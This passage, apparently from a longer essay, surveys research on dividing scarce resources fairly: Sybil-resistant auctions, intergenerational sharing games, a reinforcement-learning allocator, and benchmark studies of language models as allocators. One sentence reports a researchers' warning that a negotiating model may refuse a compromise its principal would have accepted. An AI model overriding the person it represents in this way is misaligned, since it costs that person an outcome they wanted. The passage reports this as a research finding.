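When bidders do want packages, preventing false names can greatly reduce the total value an auction achieves. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) show in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that with m goods, no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible total value. The proof assumes that the auction doesn't use chance, treats all goods alike, and meets one other mild condition. For nine goods, the limit is a fifth. In the worst case, one bidder offers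 10 for all nine, another offers just under 10 for one of them, and eight more offer just under 5 for one each. Serving the nine small bidders would be worth nearly 50, but the auction must give everything to the large bidder, because otherwise a single person could win cheaply by posing as several small ones. Selling all the goods as one package is also false-name-proof, but it guarantees only 1/m, or a ninth.

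Equal sharing without money is even more vulnerable to false names. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 is split equally among all names, and each name costs 0.1 to create. After paying for the names, someone who faces three other names makes 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two. They would do best with 14 names, making about 6.8.

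One remedy is to reduce the total reward as more names appear. If names are free, each share must at least halve whenever a name is added, or someone could gain by turning one name into two. Ten honest claimants would then receive at most 2 per cent of the reward between them, and the rest would go to waste. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find that better rules are possible if the participants know something about how many real people there are.

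The alternative is to make names expensive. In the example, a cost of 1.5 per name would deter a second one, but an honest person would also have to pay it out of a share of 2.5. The effective cost per name may also be lower than it appears. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that require a resource, such as a phone number, for each identity. If a phone number costs 1.5 and can verify five accounts, each account costs only 0.3, and cheating is profitable again. A strict enough cap on how many identities can share a resource solves this.

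Dividing a claimant's endowment among their names doesn't always remove the advantage of using several names. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges (2025)* describes a participant who enters an exchange under two names, each with half of the original endowment. This changes the mix of preferences that the exchange uses to set its prices.

All these defences assume that an extra name should not bring an extra share. An allocator that applied them to real copies would deny a share to minds with needs of their own. The allocator has to decide whether copies have separate claims before it can tell fraud from population growth.

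### Facts, values and timing

Evidence could settle parts of this dispute. A planner can investigate whether 20 people will live on the island anyway, and operators can test how cheaply an attacker can open accounts. For digital minds, the most important questions are whether they have experiences and how much they cost to run. Shulman and Bostrom expect them to be cheaper to support than humans, but one objection to their paper is that it offers little evidence for this. If a digital mind cost as much to support as a human, the same budget would attract far fewer copies.

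Other parts depend on values. No fact about the islanders can show whether the critical level should be 1 or 3, although the planner should build for 20 people if it is 1 and for 10 if it is 3. Brain science and computer science also cannot determine whether a copy should get a smaller share because of what its original did.

The allocator can still choose when to make these decisions. If a quota on copying takes effect before anyone makes copies, it takes nothing from any digital mind, because the minds it prevents never exist. If the allocator waits until there are 90 copies, imposing the same limit on their total share means taking resources from 90 minds that need them.

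## How people and AI systems allocate in experiments

Only people already here can limit copying in time or leave a lake healthy for the next century. People who come later cannot reward them for doing so or punish them for failing. Experiments show how often people protect latecomers anyway, and what happens when software divides the resources instead.

### A pool passed from group to group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, used a game to study how people share a resource with those who come after them. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each takes between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group of five. If they take more, the pool stays empty and all later groups get nothing. Each group has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five groups on average. The later groups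 are made up of real players who arrive after the first group has decided.

When each player chose alone, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, which would sustain the pool if everyone did it. Hauser and colleagues started 20 games this way, and 18 continued to a second generation. Only four of these still had a full pool. Two were left by the third generation and none by the fourth. A minority of greedy players caused most of the depletion. If cooperative players take 10 units each and the others take 20, the pool survives only when all five players cooperate. With 68 per cent cooperators, the chance of that is about 15 per cent.

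In another 20 games, the players voted on how much to take and everyone took the median vote, so three cooperative players out of five could decide the outcome. With the same mix of players as before, a group would have at least three cooperators about 81 per cent of the time. The share of cooperators also rose to 88 per cent, which raises that figure to almost 99 per cent. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Hauser and colleagues think that some players want to help later groups but fear that others will empty the pool anyway, and that a binding vote reassures them.

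The vote also worked fairly well when cooperation required more restraint. In one version the group could sustainably take only 30 units, so each player had to settle for 6 when they could have taken 20. Each cut of ten units in the sustainable amount lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Each drop of ten percentage points in the probability of a next generation lowered it by about 5.

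A vote that binds only some of the players hardly helps. In a further 20 games, three players voted and the other two took as much as they liked. If the voters take 10 each, the pool survives only if the other two take no more than 20 between them, so one greedy player is usually enough to ruin it. A fishing quota that some boats can ignore has the same weakness. When Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by drawing at random from the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 per cent under partial voting.

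Voting worked here because most players were willing to give something up for strangers. If most had been selfish, they would have voted to take everything, and the others would have had to do the same.

### Speaking for people who are absent

Another remedy is to give someone the job of representing later groups. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which students made decisions in groups of three. Groups in which one member had to act as a deputy for future generations made more sustainable choices. The deputy can't outvote the other two members, so he or she has to persuade one of them or find one who already agrees. The paper also reports that people do more for later groups after imagining themselves in a future generation's place.

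The deputy's position is odd because the people they represent can't instruct or dismiss them. A student who plays the deputy for an hour has little reason to act against those people's interests, though an official with a budget to defend might have more.

Self-interest can also increase cooperation. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future*, gave players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves in the next generation. This made them more cooperative, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the chatter made the group seem larger and a player's own chance of benefiting seem smaller. If so, players cooperated partly to save for themselves, and that part of their cooperation would disappear if only strangers could benefit.

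Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, asked each group to pay for something that only later groups would enjoy. Players could punish only members of their own generation. Groups seldom raised enough money without punishment, and although they did better with it, they still didn't reliably raise enough.

In all these games, a generation lasts minutes or days. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next generation was four other participants who came to the laboratory about a week later. Players can easily imagine such people, and may therefore be more generous to them than to people living in 2300.

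### An allocator trained on human play

In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to divide a shared fund among players. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. The score was the number of votes the network's rule for dividing the fund won from the players. The winning rule combined redistribution with penalties for people who contributed little. The fund had a fixed size, so there was no risk of using it up.

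Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) removed that limitation in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In their game, a pool holds up to 200 units. Each round, the allocator gives some or all of it to four players, who keep part of what they get and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent before it goes back into the pool. If the allocator hands out all 200 units and the players return about 71 per cent, the pool refills and they keep about 57 units between them. If they return too little for too long, the pool runs out permanently.

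The training had three stages:

1. Several hundred groups of people played under simple allocation rules.
2. The researchers trained networks to imitate these players.
3. They trained the allocator on the imitations, with the total amount that players kept over the whole game as its score.

Then 160 new groups, divided evenly among four rules, played 40 rounds each. The equal rule gave everyone the same share. The proportional rule gave each player a share of the pool equal to their share of the last round's returns. The mixed rule averaged the two. The fourth rule was the trained network. The table gives inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone keeps the same amount and 1 when one person keeps everything.

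| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Of these, all four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained network | 65% | More than half | Just over 0.2 |

Equal shares let players keep everything and rely on others to refill the pool. Inequality was low under that rule mostly because everyone was equally poor. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, and so never has anything to return again. Players kept about 150 per cent more under the network than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three rules.

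Nobody had told the network to care about equality, but it divided the pool more evenly when the pool was full. When the pool was low, it favoured players who returned a lot. It cut off those who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula that people can understand. With R units in the pool, a player gets

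w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (their fraction of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²².

The large exponent makes the rule strict until the pool is almost full. Someone who returned nothing gets 50 units from a pool of 200, about 4 from a pool of 180 and practically none from a pool of 100.

In a second experiment, this formula produced about as much for the players as the network did, with less inequality. A retrained network later produced somewhat more than the formula but again divided it less equally. Players said the formula was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play under it again. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the instructions explained how the formula worked but gave only the network's goal.

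The same four players stayed throughout, so these experiments don't test how either allocator treats newcomers. Unless the pool was nearly full, the formula would give a newcomer, who has not yet returned anything, the same as a player who kept everything. An operator could avoid this by crediting newcomers with an average return, much as the Karma scheduler starts new users with average credits. The network's training also wouldn't reward holding anything back for a fifth player, because its score counts only what the four players keep.

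### Language models as allocators

A large language model can divide goods without special training if someone describes the claimants and what they want, and asks for a fair division. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models ten problems that people had answered in an earlier study, and ran each problem 100 times.

In one problem, three people share three objects and 5 units of money. The first person values object A at 45, the second values object B at 40, and the third values object C at 45. If each person gets that object and the second also gets the money, everyone receives a total value of 45, and the division is Pareto efficient. About 55 per cent of people proposed this division, compared with 8 per cent of answers from GPT-4o, 2 per cent from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3. In another problem, a third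 of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

The models more often produced envy-free or efficient divisions. Hosseini and Khanna attribute this to the models' method of giving each object in turn to somebody who values it highly. With few people and few objects, that method often leaves nobody envious, but it makes equal outcomes unlikely. Telling a model to care about inequality barely helped. GPT-4o then found the most equal division about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models did much worse.

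The results changed when the models had to choose from a list of four or five divisions instead of inventing one. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal option in more than 60 per cent of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70 per cent overall. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. Part of the difficulty for GPT-4o and Claude therefore seems to be finding an equal division. But always choosing equality isn't obviously better. In one problem with two people and three objects, the perfectly equal division gives each person 35 and discards an object, while another division leaves both better off, with 80 and 40.

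*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested three of the same model families on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. When asked to be fair, the models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total value. But they did poorly on the weaker test of envy, which ignores one good in the other person's share. On average, the most envious person's share was worth only 17 to 36 per cent of what this test requires. Allocations that maximised Nash welfare passed the test every time and still achieved 86 per cent of the highest total.

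Calling the goods heirlooms or machines made little difference. Leaving out the word "fair" and stating the envy test as a mathematical puzzle helped most. GPT-4o and Gemini then stopped failing the test to raise total value, but Claude continued to. An operator who wants a particular standard should therefore state it exactly. An ordinary algorithm is even safer for a standard this well defined.

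All these models are now old. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and tested models as claimants instead of allocators. It used the answers of 150 people to ten questions each about a pirate who shares ten items of treasure with three others, and put the same questions to each model. People called their share acceptable 73 per cent of the time, but only 31 per cent kept it when asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. GPT-5.6 Terra's figures were low on both questions, at 30 and 26 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose, unlike people's, from 25 to 46 per cent.

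GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61 per cent of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, did so 67 per cent of the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, though a substantial fraction of people did. Han and colleagues warn that if people send models to negotiate for them over goods that can't be divided, a strict model may refuse a compromise that the person it represents would have accepted.

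### One at a time or side by side

Whether a model judges requests one at a time or side by side can change who gets help. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for financial assistance that varied the applicant's apparent race and gender. The models favoured minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but put some of those groups at a disadvantage when they ranked the same kinds of requests side by side. Nobody applied after the first decision in this test, but the difference is relevant to a changing population. A charity that answers each letter as it arrives rates applicants one at a time, while one that waits until the end of the month ranks them, so the same model could treat a group well at the first charity and badly at the second.

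*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer test in which 20 models handed out tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and getting a task counted as a benefit. The score multiplied equality by tasks completed per unit of cost. Most models gave the best recipients far more tasks than the others. The top model scored 30, while a rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks so far scored 36. Choosing at random scored 28, better than 15 of the 20 models. Threats and temptations in the instructions made the models' choices more equal, so their priorities were easy to change. The two goals could be weighed in other ways, but the simple rule's success makes it hard to argue for using a language model when the task is this well defined.

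In that test, tasks arrived over time but the set of recipients was fixed. No published experiment appears to have asked a language model to divide a scarce resource among claimants when some of them arrive after its first decision. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a model chooses which of two patients should get a treatment slot and is then given new information, such as that one of them is a caregiver, but no new patients arrive. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) includes newcomers. Language-model agents decide how much to give one another, and in each of ten generations the richer half survive and new agents replace the rest. But the agents give directly to one another, and no allocator decides how much to keep for the next generation.

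The missing test would be easy to run, because theory supplies some of the answers. A researcher could give a model the storekeeper's problem, with one family at the door and a second that may come, and check whether it gives the first family 8 of the 12 kilos, the amount that protects both families best. Repeating the question with more families, different tastes or a forecast would show whether the model still holds back a sensible amount, and rewording the question would show whether the amount depends on the phrasing.

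Research on how models value delayed rewards is a poor substitute for experiments on allocation, because models may not discount other people's rewards as they discount their own. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models tend to discount the future hyperbolically, as people do. This gives the distant future more weight than discounting at a constant rate, but preferences can reverse as rewards get closer. Suppose a reward n years away counts for 1/(1 + n) of its value. A reward of 10 today is then preferred to 15 next year, which counts for only 7.5. If both are delayed by another ten years, the 15 is preferred, because it counts for 1.25 and the 10 for 0.91. An allocator that discounted other people's rewards this way would promise to save for later claimants and break the promise when the time came.

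### When badly served users leave

An allocator can also change who its claimants are. People who get poor service from a speech recogniser or a lender may stop using it, and the next version then learns mainly from those who stayed. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this process. In each round, the share of each group that stays depends on how well the system served them, and new members join.

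Suppose two groups each gain 100 users a month. If the system keeps 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other each month, they settle at 1,000 and 500 users. A system designed to minimise the average error then gives the larger group twice as much weight. If an update raises that group's retention to 95 per cent and lowers the other's to 70 per cent, the groups settle at 2,000 and 333. In this way, a system that starts out treating both groups about equally well can become very unequal without anyone intending it.

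The paper's remedy is to minimise the error of the worst-served group, even if the operator doesn't know who belongs to it. This applies the maximin principle to accuracy, so it can also give up a large gain for most users to obtain a small one for a few.

Treating two groups equally in each round may not be enough to keep both. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) studies how groups grow or shrink under different fairness rules when people leave for different reasons. Suppose a lender approves the same fraction of applicants from two groups. If people leave because they were turned down, both groups shrink at the same rate. But if they leave because of wrong decisions, the group for which the lender's decisions are less accurate shrinks faster. The operator therefore needs to know why people leave before it can choose a rule that keeps them.

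An allocator can look successful because some claimants have dropped out. In the experiment by Koster and colleagues, 60 per cent of pools survived under the proportional rule, but only after at least one player had dropped out. A food pantry could be misled in the same way if it forecasts attendance from earlier visits. Families who get nothing at the truck's last stop may not come again, so the next forecast is lower and the pantry reserves less food for that stop. The forecast may then be accurate and the leftovers small, while the families who most needed the reserve are missing from the figures. To detect this, the pantry would have to contact people who have stopped coming.
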